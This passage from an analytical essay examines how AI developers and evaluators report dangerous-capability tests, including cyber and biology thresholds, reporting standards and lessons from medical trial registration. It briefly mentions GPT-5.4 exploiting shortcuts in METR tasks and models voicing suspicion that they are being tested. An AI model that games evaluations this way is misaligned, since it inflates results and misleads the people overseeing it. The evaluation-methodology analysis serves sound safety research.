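Part of the dispute arose because two versions of a model were both called Mythos Preview. Some testers had used an early version, which was very close to GPT-5.5, while Glasswing partners received a much stronger one. Several of the first benchmarks were also nearly saturated, so even a large difference in ability would have produced a small difference in scores. Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) reported that GPT-5.5-Cyber matched Mythos in outside tests at both finding and exploiting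 flaws. Epoch's comparison used the ordinary GPT-5.5, so the two reports don't necessarily conflict.

The reported improvement also depended on the kind of test. In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the UK government's AI Security Institute reported "continued improvement" on single hacking challenges but "significant improvement" on simulated attacks with many steps. According to Epoch AI, Mythos completed one of these simulations in three of ten attempts, and no other model had completed it.

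The evidence on finding flaws is harder to interpret. Across 21 notable organisations, the number of serious flaws recorded was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it (about 3.6 times the baseline) in May. Extra spending may explain some or all of this increase, because Glasswing came with up to $100 million in credits for using the model. Organisations that searched 3.6 times as much code with an older model might have found just as many flaws. Separating the model's ability from the extra spending would require giving an older model the same code and budget.

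A sceptic can point to curl, widely used software that its maintainers had already checked with several AI tools. Mythos found one minor flaw in it and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that Mythos found more than earlier tools had, and Epoch infers that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws. But if the earlier tools had left only one flaw, even a perfect tool would have found only one, so curl is a poor test of how much better Mythos is. The false alarms can also be read two ways. The maintainers thought there were few, and four don't take long to check, but they made up four of the five flaws reported.

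Insurance Journal's *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026) played down the danger but also included evidence of progress. An unnamed source said Mythos found more than earlier models did, with less detailed instructions. Anthony Grieco, Cisco's head of security, said it searched large amounts of code much faster and helped experienced staff reduce false alarms.

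"Leap" is therefore a fair description of how well the released version exploits flaws, while "overhyped" is a reasonable objection to the claim about finding them. Epoch thinks the practical gain in finding flaws probably comes from fewer false alarms and better judgement of which flaws are serious. That could still matter a lot to a security team, because people have to check what the model reports.

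### System cards in late 2026

By September 2026, OpenAI had begun giving a number and its origin for each biology threshold. The card for GPT-6 Astra reports four tests for the High level, with thresholds based on the scores of human experts:

| Test | Threshold | Astra, refusals counted as wrong | Astra, refusals counted as right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
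| Errors in published protocols | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Tacit knowledge | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Errors in unpublished protocols | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

Astra passes two thresholds if refusals count as wrong answers and three if they count as right. OpenAI counts them as right, because a model that refuses may know the answer. It concluded that, as a precaution, it should treat Astra as High. OpenAI did not treat o3 as High, even though o3 had also scored near or above experts on most of its tests. This suggests that OpenAI now needs less evidence to call a model dangerous, but the two cards don't use exactly the same tests and baselines.

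The tacit knowledge test has only 60 questions, and Astra's scores correspond to 38 right answers and 16 refusals. Leaving out the refusals gives 38 of 44, or 86%, which is also above the threshold. Astra's true ability would be below 80% only if it could answer nine or fewer of the 16 questions it refused. OpenAI could check this by giving the questions to a version of Astra without refusal training, as it did when testing for the next level up, Critical.

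OpenAI is considering retiring two of the three tests that Astra passed, since they may be saturated. A summary would then change from "above three of four thresholds" to "above one of two", although Astra would be just as capable. OpenAI also says that laboratory studies of uplift may change its conclusion, but not how large an effect would move the model out of High.

The thresholds for the Critical level in biology are less certain. A model reaches this level if it could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or could do all the engineering without human help. There are no expert scores to use as a benchmark for these abilities, so OpenAI set three of the four thresholds partly by surveying 14 outside experts, and it expects to revise them. Astra came closest to a threshold on a test that involved predicting how well variants of a virus's shell package genetic material,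 scoring 0.528 against a threshold of 0.600. Lowering that threshold modestly would reverse the result.

The cybersecurity thresholds are descriptions rather than scores. A model reaches Critical if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help. In August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* said that the company could not rule out that Astra had reached Critical. In September, the company said that it had. Working alone, Astra took 29 hours to break into a build of a widely used browser that lacked some of the usual protections, and another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. It also took control of an operating system within 12 hours.

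A sceptic could say that a browser and an operating system aren't "many" systems. The security company Irregular found that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges, compared with 34 for the previous model, but saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. OpenAI chose the more cautious reading and added safeguards because of the rating, whereas in 2025 developers had tended to resolve doubts in the model's favour.

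When OpenAI rated Astra's ability to speed up AI research, it still didn't state its threshold in the text. Astra fixed 78% of 41 real bugs from OpenAI's research, and the company wrote only that this was below its threshold for High, so readers can't tell how far Astra fell short. In November, OpenAI rated the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, High in this category. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, an often critical review, Mowshowitz (2026) gave the company credit for admitting this. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) also separates the tests it used to assess each level from "additional informational assessments", so readers can see which results the rating depends on.

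Anthropic often argues that a model is safe by comparing it with its other models. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 states that the model is not more capable overall than Fable 5, which Anthropic had assessed as posing very low alignment risk, and that it shows no new concerning alignment properties. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 also states that the model does not advance Anthropic's frontier. The comparison with Fable 5 is stronger than the 2025 comparison of Sonnet 4 with Opus 4, because Anthropic had judged the risk from Fable 5 to be low but had been unable to rule out danger from Opus 4. But if Anthropic was wrong about Fable 5, it may be wrong about Opus 5 too. A model that is less capable overall can also still be better at one dangerous task. Anthropic rated Sonnet 5's alignment risk as very low but higher than that of earlier Sonnet models.

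Google DeepMind sets intermediate levels below its critical ones. ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, a summary by a company that tracks changes to AI policies, reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro reached Google's alert threshold for cybersecurity but not the Critical Capability Level above it. A headline could truthfully say either that the model had triggered an alert or that it was below the critical level. According to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis of the company's updated policy, Google has also added Tracked Capability Levels, which trigger an assessment and safeguards before a risk becomes critical. With more levels, less depends on any one threshold, and readers get a better idea of how close a model is to the next, though they still need to know which results would move it there.

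## Reporting standards and what they would settle

Since 2025, several groups have written standards for what system cards and other evaluation reports should contain. Most call for evaluators to disclose their choices, but few specify which choices to make or require evaluators to make them before seeing the results.

### STREAM

The most detailed standard for tests of dangerous abilities is STREAM, which covers benchmarks on chemical and biological weapons. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, drew it up after consulting 23 experts from government, universities, civil society and AI companies. It has 28 criteria. A report earns half a point for meeting a criterion's minimum and a full point for meeting all of it. These criteria matter most for interpretation:

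| Subject | Minimum | Also needed for full credit |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Whether a score could be strong evidence for or against a dangerous ability | Which scores would count either way, and whether the developer chose them before the test |
| Grader model | Which model it is, how it grades, and whether anyone checked its grades | An example of its instructions, how it combines repeated grades, and a measure of agreement |
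| Score | The most suitable summary, such as the average or the best run | The reason for choosing that summary |
| Uncertainty | A confidence interval or similar measure | The number of runs |
| Conclusion | What evidence would have changed it | Whether the developer registered this in advance |

The last criterion would have required OpenAI to state what result would have led it to rate o3 High.

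But a report can earn full credit and still support opposite conclusions. McCaslin and colleagues illustrate their criteria with a fictional model that averages 47.3% on a test and scores 68.8% on its best run, and with human experts who average 62%. If these figures describe the same test, a developer could say that the model performs below expert level, and a critic could say that it can exceed that level. STREAM also covers only the reporting, so a report on a badly designed test can meet its criteria. The criterion on registration, read literally, gives full credit even to a developer who states that it registered nothing.

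*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, October 2025) scored the reports for o3, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro against 23 criteria. Eight criteria were fully met by at least one report, and another eight were met only partly. No report even partly met the other seven, which included giving an example question and stating what would have falsified the conclusion.

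The 16 is a best-case figure, because for each criterion it uses the best-reported test from any of the three reports. Individual tests met far fewer criteria. One of the o3 tests met 11 of the 20 criteria that applied to it, and another met 8 of 22. No Claude test met more than 11 of 23, and no Gemini test met more than 5 of 19.

Reed and colleagues also added the missing human scores to Google's results. Gemini 2.5 Pro beat human experts on three of six tests and was plausibly level with them on the other three. Google's report showed only that the model beat earlier Gemini models. However, the comparison with experts on the virology test favors Gemini because the experts took a harder version.

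All three scorers helped write STREAM, and they acknowledge that others might score the same reports differently. They let the companies comment before finalizing the scores. The reports date from spring 2025, before STREAM existed, so the results show what developers left out at the time, not whether they later followed the standard.

### Evaluation Cards and Audit Cards

Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, took a different approach. Developers don't fill in a form. Software collects published results and shows readers what is missing. The design draws on 52 papers and on interviews with evaluators, engineers and policy staff (12 interviews according to the main text, 10 according to the abstract). Each result comes with four signals:

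- **Reproducibility**: whether the source gives the settings needed to run the test again.
- **Completeness**: how much of a 28-field record about the benchmark has been filled in.
- **Provenance**: whether the developer or someone else reported the score.
- **Comparability**: whether scores for the same model and benchmark differ by more than 5%, and which settings differed.

The software also traces each score to a particular part of a benchmark, which helps readers see what a composite score combines. For example, the 0.994 in "GPT-5 scored 0.994 on MATH" is the model's accuracy on the advanced section of a 500-question version, as reported by Artificial Analysis.

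In June 2026, the collection covered 5,816 models, 635 benchmarks and about 102,000 results (101,843 in the abstract and 101,955 in the main text). Of the 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and metric, 96.5% lacked at least one setting needed to repeat the test. Where a developer and an outside evaluator had both reported on the same model and benchmark, the outside evaluator reported 16.6% of the basic settings on average, and the developer reported none.

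The typical benchmark had only 10.7% of its record filled in. This may be due as much to the software as to the benchmarks, because the software found a matching description for only 211 of the 635. The information for some of the blank fields could be in papers that the software hadn't processed.

Even the rate of disagreement between sources depends on the denominator. Only 1.8% of model–benchmark pairs had scores from more than one party, and in 7.2% of those pairs the scores differed by more than 5%. But among 181 groups of scores in which several organisations had reported the same metric, 51.9% differed by that much. The denominator for the 7.2% figure presumably includes many pairs without comparable scores, so 51.9% is a better guide to how often sources disagree when a reader can compare them. The 5% threshold does not account for sampling error, so chance probably explains some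 of the disagreement.

*Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) focuses on the people who do the testing. It recommends that reports describe the auditors' expertise, access and resources, how the developer chose and paid them, the scope and method of the evaluation, and who reviewed the work. Reports should also justify the choices made and state assumptions and limitations.

Staufer and colleagues scored 20 existing reports from 0 to 2 on each subject. The average was 1.25 for scope, but 0.35 for access and 0.15 for how auditors were chosen and paid. Seventeen of the reports contained no information on how auditors were chosen and paid. This information matters because a developer that can block a report can choose which evaluations are published at all, and the published reports would not reveal that choice, however detailed they were.

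Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (October 2026) make such a disclosure in their METR review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They state that Anthropic could veto or redact the review but redacted nothing, and that they made minor changes after Anthropic's comments without changing their conclusions.

### Guidance from institutes and developers

The international network of AI institutes, now called NAAIMES, has members in nine countries and the European Union, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The network's guidance on automated tests left out the interpretation of results, attacks on safeguards and tests of AI agents.

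A companion post by Canada's industry department (ISED) does discuss interpretation. *What information should AI evaluators share?* recommends that evaluators state the purpose of a test, the formula or code behind each measure, the grader's instructions, the model's settings, and any conflicts of interest. It also recommends confidence intervals in almost every report.

OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) bases the design of an evaluation on the claim being tested, which may be about the most a model can do, how well its safeguards hold, or which of two models is better. To find the most a model can do, the evaluator should use the strongest realistic scaffold. To compare models, the evaluator should hold the tasks, scoring and budget constant and choose the scaffolds beforehand. OpenAI also wants reports to give the number of attempts and, where possible,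 the expected cost per success. If a model succeeds in 2% of attempts and each attempt costs $50, a success costs $2,500 on average, and a reader may learn more about the danger from that figure than from the 2%.

The playbook also recommends checking for successes that shouldn't count. METR first estimated that GPT-5.4 could complete tasks that take a person about 13 hours. Reviewers then found that the model had exploited shortcuts in some tasks, and the estimate fell to about 6 hours once METR stopped counting those runs as successes. OpenAI recommends that evaluators report which successes they disqualified, why, and how much the result depends on that judgment. Readers who disagree with the judgment can then use the other figure.

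Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (November 2026) added recommendations for designing, running and reporting tests. Anthropic explains there that when it calls a model "safer than its predecessor", it means the model scored better on a set of evaluations someone built. This definition is useful because it makes clear that a different set could give a different answer.

### What is binding

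Little of this is compulsory. NIST drafted *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* for voluntary adoption and took comments until March 2026. Princeton researchers noted in their comment, *NIST benchmark reliability*, that the draft concentrates on what models can do, and they urged NIST to cover reliability too. In November 2026, NIST requested comments on another draft, on uplift studies, in *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). A White House testing framework completed in August 2026 is also voluntary. The government had not published the framework's text or metrics when Wang (2026) reported on it in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*.

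The European Union's AI Act obliges developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them and to document attempts to break their safeguards. From August 2026, it allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act doesn't specify how to calculate an unsafe rate.

The EU's code of practice for these models, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but signing it gives companies a recognised way to show that they comply with the Act. Signatories must define measurable levels of risk in a written framework and send the European AI Office a report on each model, though the public may see only a summary. The report must include at least five randomly chosen inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, so the developer can't pick only flattering ones.

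California's frontier AI law, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish how they set and assess thresholds for catastrophic risk. They must also summarise their risk assessments when they release a new model. The law lets each company choose its own thresholds.

### Disclosing a choice and fixing it

The table compares four of the proposals on the choices that can change a conclusion. "Disclose" means the evaluator must state the choice, and "same" means the evaluator must treat all compared models alike.

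| Source of ambiguity | STREAM | Evaluation Cards | ISED | OpenAI playbook |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grading rule | Disclose | Disclose | Disclose | Disclose; same |
| Unclear answers | Disclose in part | No specific signal | Silent | Disclose refusals |
| Denominator | Disclose number of items | No specific signal | Disclose formula | Disclose in part |
| Attempts | Disclose | Disclose in part | Disclose in part | Disclose; same |
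| Grouping | Silent | Disclose | Silent | Silent |
| Combining | Disclose weights | Disclose | Silent | Silent |
| Choice of outcome | Disclose reason | Link to any registered plan | Disclose reason | Disclose claim |
| Threshold | Disclose, and say when chosen | No specific signal | Silent | Silent |
| Uncertainty | Disclose | No specific signal | Disclose | Silent |
| Display | Put figures in text, a table or a labelled graph | Fixed layout | Silent | Silent |

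Audit Cards isn't in the table because it refers evaluators to other guidance for most technical details. The EU code comes closest to fixing a threshold, since signatories write down their risk levels in a framework, but each company writes its own framework.

If a report gives the number of safe, unclear and unsafe answers at each severity level, readers can recalculate the result after counting unclear answers differently or giving severe requests more weight. They can't do this from a percentage alone, even if the report explains how the evaluator calculated it.

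Disclosing how one result was produced doesn't reveal the results that the evaluator left out. Suppose a new model and an old one are equally safe, and each fails on 10% of requests for each of five kinds of harm. An evaluator tests both models on 200 requests of each kind. For each kind, the difference between their measured failure rates has a standard error of 3 percentage points. If the five comparisons are independent, the one most favourable to the new model will on average make it look about 3.5 points safer. Reporting only that comparison would mislead readers, even if the evaluator described it fully.

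Publishing all five would solve the problem, but readers can't know there were five. A registered plan lists all five and, as in Active Site's trial, specifies the main outcome in advance.

Registration is harder to enforce for AI tests than for medical trials, because a developer can run a benchmark privately in an afternoon, look at the score and then register the plan. A date stamp doesn't rule this out. The plan is more credible if the developer files it before the final model exists, or if an outside institute keeps the test items and runs the test itself. ISED already recommends holding back part of a benchmark, though its aim is to stop developers from training on it.

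Nobody seems to have made registering evaluation plans routine yet. Evaluation Cards has a field for a link to a registered plan, but it was empty for every benchmark in the collection.

### What checklists and registration did for medicine

Medical journals have much longer experience with both remedies. CONSORT, a checklist for reports of randomised trials, first appeared in 1996. A 2012 Cochrane review by Lucy Turner and colleagues examined 50 evaluations of the checklist, covering 16,604 trials. Reports in journals that endorsed CONSORT appeared more complete on 25 of 27 measures, but only five of the differences were statistically significant.

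The biggest difference was in how many reports adequately explained how researchers hid the next patient's treatment group from the people enrolling patients. In endorsing journals, 45% of reports did, compared with 22% elsewhere, so more than half were still inadequate even in the endorsing journals. Some of the difference may be because endorsing journals attracted more careful authors.

A randomised experiment avoids that problem. In 2016, Sally Hopewell and colleagues reported that a web tool giving authors a CONSORT checklist tailored to their trial made little difference, if any. Among 197 trial reports, those from authors who had the tool covered 51% of the relevant items on average, compared with 47% for the others (95% confidence interval for the difference, −2 to 10 points).

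Registration may have had a larger effect. Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin looked at 55 large trials funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on their main outcome. Of the 25 published afterwards, when researchers had to register their main outcome, only two (8%) did. The drop could be because researchers had previously chosen their main outcome after seeing the data. But this is a before-and-after comparison, and better standard care could also have made new treatments look less effective.

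Registration didn't stop researchers from switching outcomes. In 2009, Sylvain Mathieu and colleagues found 147 adequately registered trials among 323 published ones, and in 46 of the 147 (31%) the published main outcome differed from the registered one. They could judge the effect of the change in 23 of those 46 trials, and in 19 it favoured a statistically significant result.

A decade later, Ben Goldacre and colleagues checked 67 new trials in five leading journals, all of which endorsed CONSORT. The average trial correctly reported 76% of its planned main outcomes and 55% of its secondary ones, and added about five outcomes without saying they were new. The team sent correction letters about 58 trials, and the journals published 23 of them. Finding these discrepancies required both a registered plan and someone to check the published trial against it.

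Legal reporting duties also need enforcement. US law requires many clinical trials to post their results within a year of finishing. Nicholas DeVito and colleagues reported in 2020 that only 41% of 4,209 trials had met the deadline, and that the regulator had never fined anyone for missing it.

The medical evidence suggests that AI developers will report somewhat more if they adopt a checklist, and that having an outsider compare the report with a registered plan would help more than making the checklist longer.

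### Cost, secrecy and bad measures

Reporting standards add work for developers, but McCaslin and colleagues reply that many of their criteria take only a few sentences to meet and that a template could save time. This is fair for facts the developer already has, such as the number of items. Recruiting experts for a human baseline is expensive, but STREAM gives credit to a developer who explains why it did not recruit them. A file with one row per run, giving the item's number, its category and the label, would take almost no work to produce and would let readers recompute most rates.

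Release deadlines are a better reason for leaving details out of a report. Testers have sometimes had only days to interpret results, so STREAM recommends reporting how long they had. Registration could help, since a developer can write the plan and the threshold before the model is ready. The developer would then make the decision that takes the most thought before the busiest week.

Some details would help an attacker. STREAM lets developers withhold them if an independent party sees them and confirms the relevant facts in the report. ISED suggests different versions for the public, trusted institutions and developers. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes a more extensive arrangement, in which a METR team gets access similar to an employee's and publishes its risk assessments. These measures keep dangerous details private, but the public then has to trust the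 evaluator's judgment. Developers have little security reason to omit grading totals or the date they chose a threshold, since neither would normally help anyone build a weapon.

Developers may also fill in a checklist without much care. McCaslin and colleagues tried to prevent this by replacing vague questions with specific ones, such as whether anyone had independently reviewed the answer key. But a developer can still get full credit for an unchecked grader model by briefly explaining why nobody checked it. Adding up the points also creates another composite score, so a developer can make up for a missing threshold by describing the question format well. Reuel and colleagues avoid this by giving no overall grade.

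The most serious objection is that a uniform rule can keep a bad measure in use. On SecureBio's virology test, OpenAI asked o3 to choose one answer from a list, and o3 scored 59%, the same as the older o1. SecureBio recommends a harder format, in which the model must pick out every correct answer. In that format, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. A standard that required the easier format would have hidden the improvement.

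ISED warns that rigid rules can also encourage developers to game them. This is mainly a reason not to require everyone to use the same measure, and it applies less to an evaluator committing to a measure for one test. An evaluator who later finds a better measure can report results on both and explain the change. METR did something similar when it expanded its task set and retested models under the new setup so that readers could compare them fairly.

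### A specimen report

The following invented report fits on one page. A developer has tested a new model, N, against its predecessor, P. One reader thinks N is safer, and another thinks it is more dangerous.

| Subject | Entry |
|---|---|
| Registered plan | The developer filed it with an outside institute before Model N was finished. |
| Main outcome | The number of severe requests that get at least one unsafe answer in five attempts. If Model N exceeds 10 out of 100, it needs extra safeguards. |
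| Secondary outcome | Unsafe answers as a share of all runs. |
| Changes to the plan | Before testing, the developer removed 20 of 420 requests because reviewers disagreed about their severity. |
| Items and runs | 300 mild and 100 severe requests, with five runs of each per model. No runs crashed. |
| Tested systems | Both models had refusal training but no classifiers or tools. |
| Grading | A grader model labelled each answer safe, unclear or unsafe. "Unsafe" means specific, usable help. Two people regraded 200 answers without knowing which model wrote them, and agreed with the grader on 188. |
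| Unclear answers | The main analysis counts them as safe. |
| Suspicion of a test | Model P voiced it in 120 runs and Model N in 180. Without those runs, the unsafe rates are 7.2% and 3.7%. |
| Decision | Release Model N with extra safeguards against severe requests. |

| Result | Model P | Model N |
|---|---|---|
| Mild runs, unsafe | 120 of 1,500 | 45 of 1,500 |
| Mild runs, unclear | 30 of 1,500 | 30 of 1,500 |
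| Severe runs, unsafe | 20 of 500 | 25 of 500 |
| Severe runs, unclear | 5 of 500 | 20 of 500 |
| All runs, unsafe | 7.0% | 3.5% |
| Severe requests with an unsafe answer | 8 of 100 | 15 of 100 |
| Severe requests with an unsafe or unclear answer | 10 of 100 | 24 of 100 |
| Severe requests on which only this model gave an unsafe answer | 4 | 11 |

Model N's unsafe rate over all runs is 3.5 percentage points lower (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 5.4, allowing for repeated runs of the same request). Its share of severe requests with an unsafe answer is 7 points higher (−0.5 to 14.5).

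The first reader can point out that the unsafe rate halved. To test this, the second reader can count every unclear answer against Model N and none against Model P. N's rate is still lower, at 6% compared with 7% for P. The result also holds for most mixes of requests. If a share *s* of requests is severe, P's unsafe rate is 8 − 4*s* percent and N's is 3 + 2*s* percent, so N's is lower as long as fewer than five sixths of requests are severe.

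The second reader can point out that Model N gave an unsafe answer to almost twice as many severe requests as Model P. N's count is still higher, at 15 requests to P's 10, when unclear answers are treated in the way least favourable to this reader's case. But the confidence interval for the difference includes zero, and counting single runs shrinks the gap to 1 percentage point (4% for P and 5% for N). The evidence that N is worse than P on severe requests is therefore weak.

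The decision about safeguards depends on the registered limit of 10, not on that comparison. Model N exceeded the limit whether unclear answers count as safe or unsafe, and the developer can't use the halved unsafe rate in place of that result.
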